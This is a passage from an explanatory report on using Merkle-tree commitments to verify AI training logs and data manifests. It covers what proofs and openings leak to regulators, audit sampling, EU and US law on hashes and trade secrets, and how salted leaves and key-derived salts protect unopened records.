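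A reader who knows the model's size, the batch size and the type of chip can use the log's pace to estimate how many chips the developer has. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, and the European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for this chip. If the chips achieved 40% of their peak, a step of 16 million tokens would take six seconds, and the log would gain 14,400 records a day. A reader who saw that pace and assumed that the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of their peak would calculate that the developer had between 13,000 and 22,000 of them.

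Frequent roots also reveal interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, nearly nine a day, while useful training took up more than 90% of the time. The average interruption therefore took up at most 17 minutes. At six seconds a step, a 17-minute stop would reduce the records added in an hour from 600 to 430. That drop would be obvious from hourly roots but hard to pick out from daily ones, which show only the day's total.

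Meta's throughput also varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because midday heat slowed the chips. This amounts to 6 to 12 records an hour. A reader with several weeks of hourly roots could probably detect the cycle and might infer the data centre's time zone from it.

A record's position can also reveal restarts. After a failure, the developer normally reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. The log only grows, so the repeated steps get new records and the leaf index runs ahead of the step number. If each of 466 interruptions had forced Meta to repeat 50 steps, a log with one record per step would have ended up 23,300 records ahead. Opening one record from late in the run reveals the gap, because the record contains the step number and the proof contains the index.

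The developer might instead delete the records made since the checkpoint and continue from there. But if it had already handed over a root covering those records, it could no longer produce a valid consistency proof. It can avoid both problems by adding records to the log only after saving the checkpoint that follows them.

Someone who sees only the roots on a blockchain knows their dates but not the tree sizes. One opening per root would reveal the sizes, at least approximately. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an observer needs no opening, because the developer publishes commitments step by step and anyone watching the ledger can time them. The researchers defend the leak of layers and scale because the relevant rules already require developers to disclose them. That defence doesn't cover the timing of every pause, which a competitor could use to estimate when a model will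 be finished.

Consistency proofs also contain hashes that a reader can test guesses about a record against, even if the developer has never opened a record. When a log grows from three records to seven, two of the four hashes in the proof are the leaves of the last old record and the first new one. The same happens whenever the older log has an odd number of records greater than one. In the example where the log grows from 20 records to 104, the smallest blocks covered by a hash contain four records each. If a developer hands over roots only when the number of records is a multiple of 1,024, every hash in these proofs covers at least 1,024 records.

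## What does a regulator learn from many openings?

Opening one record gives weak evidence about a log of a million. To judge whether the whole log is accurate, the regulator has to open a sample of records, and in doing so it also learns things it didn't need to check.

### How many records to open

Suppose that a of the m records in a log are false, and the regulator opens v records at random. The first record opened is true with probability 1 − a/m. If it is true, all the false records are among the remaining m − 1, so the second is true with probability 1 − a/(m − 1). The product of v such factors is the probability that the sample contains no false records. When v is small compared with m, the factors are nearly equal and the product is close to (1 − a/m)^v.

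If 1% of the records are false, the probability that v randomly chosen records are all true is about 0.99^v, which first falls below 5% at v = 299. An audit of 299 random records therefore catches a 1% falsification with 95% probability, whether the log has a hundred thousand records or a billion. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use the same arithmetic in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to check that a storage company still has a customer's file. If the company has corrupted 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks reveals the damage more than 99% of the time.

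These figures assume that the regulator recognises a false record when it sees one, for example by rerunning the training step.

Small falsifications are much harder to catch. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Christian Berghoff considers a run with 2,500 transitions between checkpoints, five of them false. A verifier that opens 50 transitions misses all five about 90% of the time. It would have to open about 1,130, or 45% of the run, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A single false transition may also do a lot of damage. Berghoff points out that a developer could report an ordinary number of training steps for a transition that contained many more, and use the extra steps to train on poisoned data.

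Hardware inspections have the same problem. Shavit calculates how many chips an inspector must sample to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end. The inspector must sample 7 chips a year if the developer owns 1,000, but 771 if it owns 100,000, because the run then occupies a much smaller fraction of the chips.

Ateniese and colleagues protect files against small losses with an error-correcting code, which can repair a few damaged blocks from the others. This doesn't help with a dishonest log, since the developer would encode the false record.

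As in *OVIG*, the regulator must draw its sample after the developer has committed to the root. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking that researchers ran the training they report, the draw can come from the hash of the next block on a blockchain, which nobody knows in advance. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, specifies a public source of random numbers for the same purpose. Public randomness also prevents the regulator from picking out the records that would interest a competitor.

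Xia and colleagues try to learn more from each opening by sampling more heavily from steps with unusual losses or parameter updates. In their tests, the group of most unusual steps contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps in which the trainer had skipped the update. With sample sizes set for a 90% chance of sampling a bad step, guided audits took 49% and 67% less time than uniform ones in two learning-rate tests, but 38% more time in a test where the skipped updates looked normal. Guided audits also reveal more about the training run, because the auditor needs the loss and update size for every step to rank them, and so has the entire loss curve before opening anything.

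### What the sample shows about the rest

The opened records are a random sample of the log, so the regulator can treat them like the answers to an opinion poll. If 20% of the records come from news sites, 299 openings will estimate that share to within about 4.5 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. (The margin is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 299).)

The sampling formula applies to records from a particular publisher just as it does to false records. A publisher that supplied 1% of the records has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. A sample large enough to be likely to catch rare false records is therefore also likely to reveal equally rare secrets.

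| Records opened | Chance of finding something present in 1% of records | Chance of finding something present in 0.1% | Margin of error for a 20% share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 11.1 |
| 299 | 95% | 26% | 4.5 |
| 459 | 99% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 2,995 | over 99.9% | 95% | 1.4 |

No commitment scheme prevents this, because the regulator has to read what it opens. Salts and hiding commitments protect only the unopened records.

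Berghoff argues that checking a few transitions largely protects the developer's intellectual property, since the verifier sees only a small part of the training data. This argument works well for individual documents but poorly for the proportions of the data. If a run uses each of 10 million documents once, in random order, opening 50 of 2,500 transitions leaves 98% of the documents unread. But the verifier still sees a random sample of 200,000 documents, enough to estimate a 20% share of the data to within 0.2 percentage points.

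Each opened record also has a position, so the regulator can compare different parts of the run. With about 150 records from each half, it would easily notice a rise in the share of code from 10% to 30%. If the records include the loss, the regulator can also trace most of the loss curve from 299 of them.

The regulator also learns from the hashes in the proof paths. *Merkle Multi-Proofs*, an analysis of proofs that open several leaves at once, gives a formula for the expected number of hashes in such a proof. For 299 random openings in a tree of 2^20 records, the formula gives about 3,250 hashes, compared with 5,980 in separate proofs. The combined proof is no more private, because it omits only duplicates and hashes that the regulator can compute. About 299 of the remaining hashes are neighbouring leaves, one for each opening. If the regulator can guess the records behind them, its sample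 doubles.

With more openings, the largest blocks of unopened records under a single hash also get smaller. A single path in this tree includes a hash of half the log, but after 299 random openings the largest such block rarely exceeds 16,384 records. An edited document therefore prevents far fewer records from being matched to a public dataset.

### Estimating the number of records

If the developer withholds the tree size but shows the leaf indices, the regulator can estimate the size from the highest index in its sample. This is known as the German tank problem. From 1943, analysts at the US embassy in London used serial numbers on captured equipment to estimate German arms production. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) compares the results with German records. For August 1942, the serial-number estimate was 327 tanks, the conventional intelligence estimate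 was 1,550, and the true figure was 342. The method was less accurate for June 1940, when it gave 169 tanks against a true figure of 122, but the conventional estimate was 1,000.

*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026) explains the reasoning. If the highest of k observed serial numbers is L, the observed numbers divide the range from 1 to L into k gaps, which contain L − k unseen numbers in total, or (L − k)/k on average. The gap above L is probably about as long as the others, so the best estimate of the total is L + (L − k)/k, which equals L(1 + 1/k) − 1.

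If the regulator opens ten random records and the highest leaf index is 912,405, then L is 912,406, because leaf indices start at 0. The average gap is about 91,240, and adding it to L gives an estimate of 1,003,646 records. The typical error with ten openings is about 9%, and the regulator can be 95% confident that the log has no more than 1.23 million records. With 299 openings, the typical error falls to a third of a percent.

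A regulator who can see the length of the path gets a firmer limit on the number of records, here 1,048,576. The tank estimate is more useful when the developer also hides the path but leaves serial numbers in the records.

Starting the serial numbers at a secret value does little to hide the total. Clark and colleagues derive a formula for this case that uses only the spread s between the lowest and highest of the k observed numbers: s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1. Ten records with a spread of 820,000 give an estimate of 1,002,221. Both formulas require a random sample. A regulator that opened records only from the start of the run would greatly underestimate the total.

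### Linking two runs

A regulator that audits two models can compare hashes from their trees to look for shared training data. Without salts, identical records have identical leaf hashes, and identical blocks of records have identical hashes higher up. The regulator doesn't need to guess the content, so the comparison works as well on long, unpredictable documents as on short ones.

Suppose two data manifests each have eight files, numbered from 0, and the same tree structure as the log in the first example. The regulator opens file 5 in both and compares the paths. If h67 and h0123 match but h4 differs, the developer changed file 4 but not files 0 to 3, 6 or 7. If h0123 differs instead, opening file 0 in both manifests narrows the change down further. If the roots match, the developer has reused the entire manifest.

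In a training log, a change in the data alters the losses in all later records. Training logs are useful for spotting forks, where a developer copies a run partway through and continues it differently. If two logs of a million records share their first 600,000, the path for a late record in either log contains the same hash of the first 524,288 records. One opening from each log is enough to show the common origin, and at most about 20 more pairs would locate the fork exactly.

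Shuffling makes manifests harder to link, but a regulator can still roughly estimate their overlap by counting matching leaf hashes. Suppose two manifests list the same million documents in different random orders. If the regulator opens 2,000 entries in each, it gets about 4,000 leaf hashes per manifest, because each opening also reveals the hash of the neighbouring leaf. It can expect 16 matches between the two sets, or eight if the manifests had only half their documents in common.

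In Berghoff's scheme, the verifier needs no such estimate because it receives an unsalted hash of every item in the training set. With the hashes from two training sets, it could count exactly how many items they share, even if the models came from rival companies. Liu and Sharma use matching deliberately. Their trainer publishes hashes of the training data so that anyone who has a sample can test whether the run used it.

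A developer can prevent most linking by using fresh salts for every tree. Xia and colleagues hash each step's record with a new 256-bit random value, so the same record gets a different hash each time. If a developer reused the salts along with the records, the hashes would match again. Even with fresh salts, the regulator can compare the records it has opened. In the example with 2,000 openings per manifest, it could still expect four matches.

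Preventing linking also removes some useful evidence. Shavit describes a developer that reports one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. With unsalted hashes, the hash of one run's final checkpoint would match the hash of the next run's first checkpoint. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that the developer generates from a short seed, which the regulator can check later.

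### Getting more assurance from less disclosure

Opening more records gives the regulator more assurance but also discloses more, and how much the regulator learns for a given level of assurance depends on the design of the audit.

A regulator may not need to be 95% certain of catching tampering. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing proprietary models, calculates that if a provider has tampered with 10% of 1,000 blocks, checking ten blocks will catch it about 65% of the time. It argues that this is a strong deterrent, because being caught once permanently destroys trust. Ten openings also reveal little about the data mix, since a regulator can use them to estimate a 20% share of the data only to within about 25 percentage points. Heavy penalties can therefore replace some disclosure, although this works less well against a developer that expects to gain a lot from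 one false record.

Smaller records also limit what the regulator learns. If each record lists the 1,024 text sequences in a training step, 299 openings reveal 306,176 sequences. If batches are well mixed, the regulator can then estimate a 20% share of the training data to within 0.14 percentage points. With one record per sequence, 299 openings reveal only 299 sequences and the margin widens to 4.5 points, but the regulator still has a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of the sequences.

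The regulator can't make the records that small if it wants to rerun the training. Xia and colleagues' auditor needs the complete training state and every batch from the last checkpoint up to the step it is checking. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 20 steps, checking one random step exposes 10.5 batches on average. More frequent checkpoints would reduce this but require more storage.

For simpler checks, the developer can open only some of a record's fields if it hashes each field separately and combines those hashes into the leaf. A regulator checking total compute could then see the step number and token count without seeing the data source, and 299 such openings would reveal nothing about the data mix. Each field needs its own salt because a token count is much easier to guess than a whole record.

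The developer can also give computed answers in place of raw records. In Shavit's trusted cluster, a program checks the records and reports only whether they comply with the rules. *PrivaDE* applies a similar idea to a model's outputs, using zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of the calculations. But the regulator then finds only what it thought to ask about, whereas an inspector reading the records might notice something unexpected.

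A regulator can also combine the answers to yes-or-no questions. If it may ask whether news sites supplied more than 50% of the data, then more than 25%, and so on, each answer halves the possible range. Ten answers determine the share to within 0.1 percentage points, more precisely than 2,995 opened records would. A limit on the number of openings therefore protects the data mix only if the developer and regulator also agree on which questions the regulator may ask.

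## Which of these facts may a regulator demand anyway, and how does the law treat hashes?

Whether a proof leaks anything depends on what its reader was already entitled to know. In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose AI model must document several of the facts that a tree size reveals, and must show that documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

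### What the AI Office can ask for

Under Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the documentation for a general-purpose model includes the number of data points, their sources and filtering, the computing resources used (for example, the number of operations), the training time and the energy consumption. Article 53 requires the developer to keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. According to the code of practice that the European Commission (2025) published, this duty covers all providers of general-purpose models, except for open-source models without systemic risk, which Article 53(2) exempts.

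Under Article 91, the Commission can also ask for any additional information it needs to check whether the developer complies with the Act. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information and set a deadline. The Commission can fine a developer that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

A regulator that works out the training compute from the tree size therefore learns only a number that the developer must report anyway. The number may also help the regulator check the developer's documentation. If the documentation reports 12 trillion tokens, but the log has a million records that each cover one step of 16 million tokens, the regulator can ask about the other 4 trillion.

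The number of documents is less clear-cut, because the Act doesn't define a data point, so a developer could count tokens or text sequences instead. The tree size of its data manifest would then give the AI Office a number that the documentation lacks, although the Office could presumably request it under Article 91.

| What a proof can reveal | How the AI Office can get it without a proof | Who else has a right to it |
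|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Annex XI | Nobody in general |
| Length of the run | Annex XI | Nobody in general |
| Number of parameters | Annex XI | Companies that build on the model |
| Number of documents | Annex XI or Article 91 | The public in California, but a range is enough |
| Pauses, restarts and daily pace | Article 91, if it needs them | Nobody in general |
| The content of a neighbouring record | Article 91, if it needs it | Nobody in general |
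| Documents shared by two models | Article 91, if it needs them | Nobody in general |

The AI Office would have to explain why it needs information about pauses, neighbouring records or shared documents. Article 78 also limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary for their work. A regulator that guesses record 4 from h4 bypasses both requirements, and the developer can't object because it doesn't know about the guess.

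Companies that build products on the model are entitled to less information than regulators. According to the European Commission's *Annex 12* page, the developer must tell them the architecture and the number of parameters, but Annex XII doesn't require it to disclose the training compute or the number of data points. A tree size can help them work out these missing figures. Such companies could include a competitor that builds some of its own products on the model.

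The public gets only summaries. The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, and California's Training Data Transparency Act, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" in twelve categories. One category is the number of data points, which the developer may give as a general range. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early disclosures broad and vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists types of sources, such as publicly available internet material and licensed datasets, but copyright holders can't tell from it whether their works are included. A published proof with a tree size of 16,777,216 would be far more precise than anything these laws have produced so far.

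### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) focus on safety practices. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The statute doesn't require them to hand over token counts or training logs.

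New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes a similar duty to publish a framework and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028. Merkle proofs would be more useful to an auditor than to an office that collects incident reports, but the audits concern safety practices and may never include a training log.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer that reports under it discloses that it has trained such a model or started to. The tree size could also show how far the run exceeds that threshold. A proof that reveals nothing new to the AI Office could therefore give a Californian official a figure that SB 53 doesn't entitle the state to demand.

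### How a proof can leave the regulator's hands

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain. They must delete the data when they no longer need it. The duty presumably extends to anything they work out from a proof path, although the article refers only to information they obtain.

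Authorities may still share a proof, as confidential information, with each other and with regulators outside the EU that have suitable confidentiality arrangements. Article 78 also leaves intact any duty to provide information under national criminal law.

A copyright plaintiff may not need the regulator, because it can ask a court to order the developer to produce the proofs it has sent. The court can restrict access to the parties' lawyers and experts, but the plaintiff's expert can still match the hashes against the plaintiff's own archive.

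Regulation 1049/2001 also lets EU citizens and residents request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest.

This last rule could expose a record through its Merkle proof. An official might black out the opened record but release the hashes, which look like random characters. Anyone who had the root could guess the record, hash the guess up the path and compare the result with the root. In a log of a million records, each guess takes 21 hashes. If the record has 10 million candidates and no salt, the gaming card from the earlier examples could try them all in less than a fiftieth of a second. A developer should therefore mark the entire proof as confidential,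 including the tree size and leaf index.

### Hashes of records about people

If a record in a data manifest concerns a person, privacy law may apply to its hash as well.

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which takes action against companies that mislead consumers, warn companies in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) not to claim that hashing personal information makes it anonymous. Ed Felten, the agency's former chief technologist, wrote in 2012 that reversing hashes of Social Security numbers took less time than getting a cup of coffee. There are at most a billion such numbers, and the same gaming card could hash them all in less than a twentieth of a second.

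Two of the FTC's cases resemble attacks on a hash tree. The counselling service BetterHelp allegedly sent Facebook hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing and find out who was seeking help. Nomi hashed the device identifiers of people in shops. Each device's hash stayed the same, so Nomi could track a person without reversing it. Unsalted leaves can be linked across two data manifests in the same way.

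The FTC post, which was still online in July 2026, is not a binding rule. It concerns companies' privacy claims and includes a footnote acknowledging that secure hash functions have valid security uses. A developer that commits to a manifest with a hash tree therefore doesn't do what the post warns against, unless it tells people that the hashes are anonymous.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives more detailed advice in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, finalized on 7 July 2026. The guidelines matter most to a developer that records hashes on a blockchain, where deletion is practically impossible.

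The EDPB considers plain hashes generally insufficient to protect personal data on a public blockchain. It prefers a salted hash or a keyed hash, which takes a secret key as an extra input. Both are still personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but once the developer deletes the salt or key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data. The EDPB most favours perfectly hiding commitments, which conceal their content even from a reader with unlimited computing power. Once the developer deletes the data and the secret value that opens the commitment, what remains on the chain is useless. Salted SHA-256 leaves count as salted hashes rather than perfectly hiding commitments, because their secrecy depends on limits to computing power.

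The guidelines are not entirely consistent. They recommend a keyed hash or a commitment in one passage if personal data has to go on a blockchain, but a later passage advises against recording hashed personal data there at all. They also apply only in part to a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself, and a root that the developer sends directly to a regulator isn't on a blockchain. Some respondents to the public consultation wanted the EDPB to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. The EDPB (2026) declined, but said that zero-knowledge proofs can help reduce risks if developers test them carefully.

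The choice between these methods matters when a person asks the developer to erase their data. Deleting the record doesn't remove its hash from the tree or from proofs the regulator already holds, and changing the leaf would change the root. With a salted leaf, the developer can delete the salt along with the record, but an auditor who later draws that record at random will find it missing. The GDPR lets a developer keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation. But Annex XI requires a description of the training data, not the individual records, so a developer may struggle to rely on this exception.

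### Personal data for one reader, anonymous for another

A hash's legal status can depend on who holds it. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) set out the principle in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It gave 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, after replacing each author's name with a random code. Only the Board could connect the codes to the authors.

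In its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the CJEU explains that pseudonymized data is not always personal data and may be anonymous for a recipient that can't identify anyone. The parties withdrew what was left of the case in December 2025. But LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, still considers the judgment binding.

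The codes were random, so Deloitte could not have found the authors by guessing and hashing. That method can work on an unsalted leaf because anyone can compute the leaf from the record. A reader who holds only salted leaves is much closer to Deloitte's position.

The ruling may help a regulator less than it might help Deloitte. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat a legal power to obtain identifying information as a means that the holder is reasonably likely to use. Since the AI Office can demand records under Article 91, a salted sibling hash could be personal data when the AI Office holds it but anonymous when a journalist receives the same proof. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

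Under the draft, a hash also becomes personal data for the regulator if the regulator is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who can identify the person. In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company shares anonymised data with a local authority. The authority would never break into the company's servers to identify people, but criminals who intercepted the data might. Hashes carry the same risk if the developer protects its salts poorly.

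Hashing doesn't remove the duty to tell people who receives their data. The CJEU held that this duty depends on what the organisation collecting the data knows when it collects it, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. EU law doesn't count public authorities as recipients when they receive data for a particular inquiry. It is less clear whether this exception applies when a developer sends an authority proofs after every training run.

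None of this settles whether a hash that covers many people's records is anonymous. Nobody could feasibly guess a million private emails from a root, which suggests that the root is anonymous. But if a block contains documents from a public dataset, a reader can confirm all of them at once. The anonymisation draft warns that membership of a dataset can itself be revealing, and gives the example of someone working out that a person named Alex belongs to a rowing club. A match with a dataset of posts from a patients' forum could reveal much more. The law may also change, because the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would write into the GDPR a definition of personal data that depends on who is reading it.

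### Can a root or a proof path be a trade secret?

The law here is also unsettled. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, a trade secret is information that is not generally known or readily accessible to people in the field and has commercial value because it is secret. Its holder must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law uses a similar test.

A Merkle root on a public blockchain can't be a trade secret because it isn't secret. An unpublished root might qualify, but its commercial value would be hard to show, since a reader can use it only to confirm a guess at the complete log. The case for protecting a proof path is stronger because a competitor could use it to recover a neighbouring record. The tree size is an ordinary business figure, and whether it is a trade secret shouldn't depend on whether it appears in a proof.

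xAI argues that California's Training Data Transparency Act forces it to reveal trade secrets. According to Orr, a federal court denied the challenge in March 2026 and xAI is appealing. The case concerns written summaries of training data, so the courts may not decide anything about hashes.

Publishing unsalted hashes may also weaken the legal protection of the hashed records. If a developer releases the hash of a record that has only 10 million possible values, a competitor could argue that the record is now readily accessible, or that the developer failed to take reasonable steps to protect it. The Directive also allows people to discover a secret by testing a publicly available object. If a court counted hashing guesses as testing, a competitor that recovered a record from a published proof would have acquired it lawfully.

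## Do salted leaves stop the guessing?

Salted leaves stop a reader from confirming guesses about unopened records if the salts are long, random and secret. The developer draws a random salt for each record and hashes the two together, so the leaf is H(salt, record) instead of H(record). The rest of the tree is built the same way as without salts.

In the log with eight records, the developer draws eight salts, s0 to s7, and computes h5 as the hash of s5 followed by record 5. To open record 5, the developer sends the record, its salt s5 and the usual three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The regulator hashes s5 followed by record 5 to get h5, then uses the three hashes to compute the root. The salt adds 16 or 32 bytes to the proof.

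The developer keeps the other seven salts. If the regulator again narrows record 4 to 10 million candidates, hashing them won't reveal which one is right, because h4 now also depends on s4. Even if the regulator knew record 4 exactly, confirming it could take 2^128 attempts with a 128-bit salt, or 390 billion billion years on the gaming card from the earlier examples. The higher hashes are even harder to match, since h67 depends on two secret salts and h0123 on four.

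### How small the remaining risk is

In *zkSNARKs in the ROM with Unconditional UC-Security*, Chiesa and Fenzi (2024) prove a limit on what a salted tree can leak. They use the random-oracle model, a common simplification that treats the hash function as a table where anyone can look up an input and each new input gets a fresh random string.

In this model, a salted leaf looks like a random string unrelated to its record unless the reader looks up exactly that record with exactly that salt. A lookup with the right record and all but one bit of the salt correct returns another unrelated random string. The reader therefore has to guess the whole salt, and each lookup has at most a 1 in 2^r chance of matching a particular salt of r bits.

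The proof compares the developer's tree with a fake one, made by a program that has only the opened records and uses random strings for all the other leaves. The fake can't reveal anything about the unopened records because the program never had them. Chiesa and Fenzi show that a reader can tell the two trees apart only by guessing a salt correctly, even if the reader chose all the records. A salted tree therefore passes the hiding test that a plain hash tree fails.

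If the tree has l leaves and the reader sees only the root and makes t lookups, the reader's advantage in telling the trees apart is at most

l × (t + 2l − 1) / 2^r.

For a log of 2^20 records, this limit is about t/2^108 with 128-bit salts and t/2^236 with 256-bit salts, if t is much larger than the number of records. The limit is about the same for a reader who also has one opening, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of openings. The table shows the limit for a year of computing on the gaming card and the mining chips from the earlier examples.

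| Hardware running for a year | Lookups | Limit with 128-bit salts | Limit with 256-bit salts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 8.7 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^-15 | 7.9 × 10^-54 |
| A thousand mining chips | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^-8 | 5.7 × 10^-47 |
| A million mining chips | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^-5 | 5.7 × 10^-44 |

The figures for 128-bit salts overstate the risk for most logs. If all the records differ, a lookup can hit only one salt, because each lookup contains one record. The limit is then about t/2^128, and a million mining chips would have a chance of about 1 in 50 billion. The extra factor of a million matters only if many records are identical, because one lookup could then hit the salt of any of them.

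The proof treats SHA-256 as a table of random answers, which it is not, so the proof is strong evidence about real logs but not a guarantee. Collision resistance alone wouldn't be enough to hide the records. A function that returned the SHA-256 hash of its input followed by the input's last byte would be just as collision-resistant, but every leaf would reveal the last byte of its record. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

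Longer salts also protect against a reader with unlimited computing power. With a 128-bit salt, that reader could try every salt with all 10 million candidates for record 4 and would almost certainly find that only the true record matches h4. With a 256-bit salt, about 63% of the wrong candidates would also match h4 with some salt, so the search could not rule them out. With a 512-bit salt, it would rule out none. These figures, too, assume that SHA-256 behaves like a random function.

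### Salts in digital credentials

The closest existing standard is SD-JWT, which Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025) define in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (RFC 9901). It is a format for digital credentials that lets people show some of the claims in a credential and withhold the rest. The issuer, such as a government office, hashes each claim with its own salt, signs the list of hashes, and gives the holder the signed list, the claims and the salts. To prove a birthdate to a bank, the holder sends the signed list, the birthdate and its salt. The bank hashes the salt, the claim's name and the birthdate together and checks that the result is in the list.

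There is no tree, so the bank sees a hash of every claim. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics*, the documentation for a library that supports the format, explains how an attacker could discover an age of 25 by guessing if its hash were unsalted. Birthdates are hardly safer, since the past 110 years contain only about 40,000 days.

Fett and colleagues recommend at least 128 random bits per salt. They require a new, independently chosen salt for every claim, so that seeing some salts doesn't help anyone guess the rest. The issuer must also hide the original order of the claims, for example by shuffling the hashes, and may add decoys. Mobile driving licences that follow ISO 18013-5 also use salted hashes.

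A developer can adopt these rules for a training log, but the regulator gets less assurance than the bank does. The bank trusts the issuer to have checked the birthdate, and the holder can't alter it. With a training log, the developer both writes the records and decides what to hide.

Fett and colleagues also advise verifiers not to store credentials after checking them, with exceptions such as legal audit requirements. A regulator without such a requirement could keep only the root and the result of each check, leaving fewer records and salts to steal.

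### How salting goes wrong

A single salt for the whole log protects it only until the first opening, which gives the regulator the salt. The regulator can then add the salt to every guess and again find record 4 in less than half a millisecond. A public salt, like the one in NSEC3, doesn't prevent this guessing even before the first opening.

Short salts also fail. A reader may already know the record and want only to confirm that it is in the log, so the salt alone must have too many possible values to search.

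| Salt length | 10 million candidate records, one gaming card | One known document, one mining chip |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 18 days | 0.02 milliseconds |
| 64 bits | 211 million years | 26 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.9 × 10^27 years | 5.4 × 10^16 years |

If the leaves had 64-bit salts, a publisher with one mining chip's worth of computing power could confirm in about a day that a neighbouring leaf contained its article. A developer worried only about strangers guessing its settings would think salts of that length were very safe.

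Long salts don't help if they come from a weak random number generator. Suppose a program produces 128-bit salts from a 32-bit starting number. When the developer opens record 5, the regulator learns s5. The regulator can then run the program from each of the 4.3 billion possible starting numbers until one produces s5 in the right place. That run also gives the other seven salts.

If a developer reuses salts when repeating a run with small changes, a reader can link the runs again, and opening a record in one log exposes the matching record in the other to guessing. For example, if the regulator opens record 4 in the first run, it learns s4 and can use it to guess record 4 in the second run from the proof for record 5. Fett and colleagues require new salts even for copies of the same credential, so that verifiers can't use the salts to link them.

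Computing the salt from the record, for instance by hashing it, saves storage but provides no secrecy. The reader can compute the salt for each guess the same way, which only about doubles the work of guessing.

A developer may also salt the wrong data. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, the trainer adds a random value when it commits to the model's parameters but not when it hashes the documents. Nobody is likely to guess all of the parameters, but many people may have copies of the documents.

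Salts of varying length also weaken binding. If the salt is "a7" and the record is "24", the developer hashes "a724". It could later say the salt was "a72" and the record was "4". Giving all salts the same length prevents this. Fett and colleagues put the salt and the claim in separate fields of a structured text format, which also marks where one ends and the other begins.

A record's length can also identify it. Every leaf is 32 bytes long, so the leaves don't reveal that length, but other files can. If a developer backs up encrypted copies of its documents with a third party, each copy is normally about as long as the original. A publisher that saw a list of exact lengths might recognise its archive from the sequence. Padding the documents to a few standard sizes before encrypting them removes most of this information.

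### Storing salts or deriving them from a key

The simplest option is to store a random salt with each record.

| Method | One million log records | Ten billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Store 16-byte salts | 16 megabytes | 160 gigabytes |
| Store 32-byte salts | 32 megabytes | 320 gigabytes |
| Derive salts from one 32-byte key | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |

At 5 kilobytes each, ten billion documents take up 50 terabytes, so even the longer salts add only 0.6%. Protecting the salts is a bigger concern than disk space, because the developer has to keep all of them secret and backed up for as long as the regulator may ask for proofs. Protecting a single key is easier.

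The developer can derive salts from a key using a keyed hash function such as HMAC-SHA-256. The salt for record 5 is the keyed hash of the run's name and the number 5. Including the name gives each run different salts. A reader who has seen thousands of these salts still can't feasibly work out the key or any other salt. But a thief who gets the key can compute every salt in the log. Derived salts also appear independent only to people without the key, so a strict reading of Fett and colleagues' rule would exclude them.

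With a single key, the developer can't give the regulator a long range of salts cheaply. It has to send them one by one or hand over the key, which exposes the entire log. A key tree, a construction that cryptographers have known since the 1980s, solves this problem. It has the same shape as the hash tree, but the developer computes it from the top down:

1. Start with one secret key, k, at the top.
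2. Use k to compute two new keys, k0123 and k4567.
3. Use k4567 to compute k45 and k67, and do the same on the other side.
4. Use k45 to compute the salts s4 and s5, and so on for the other pairs.

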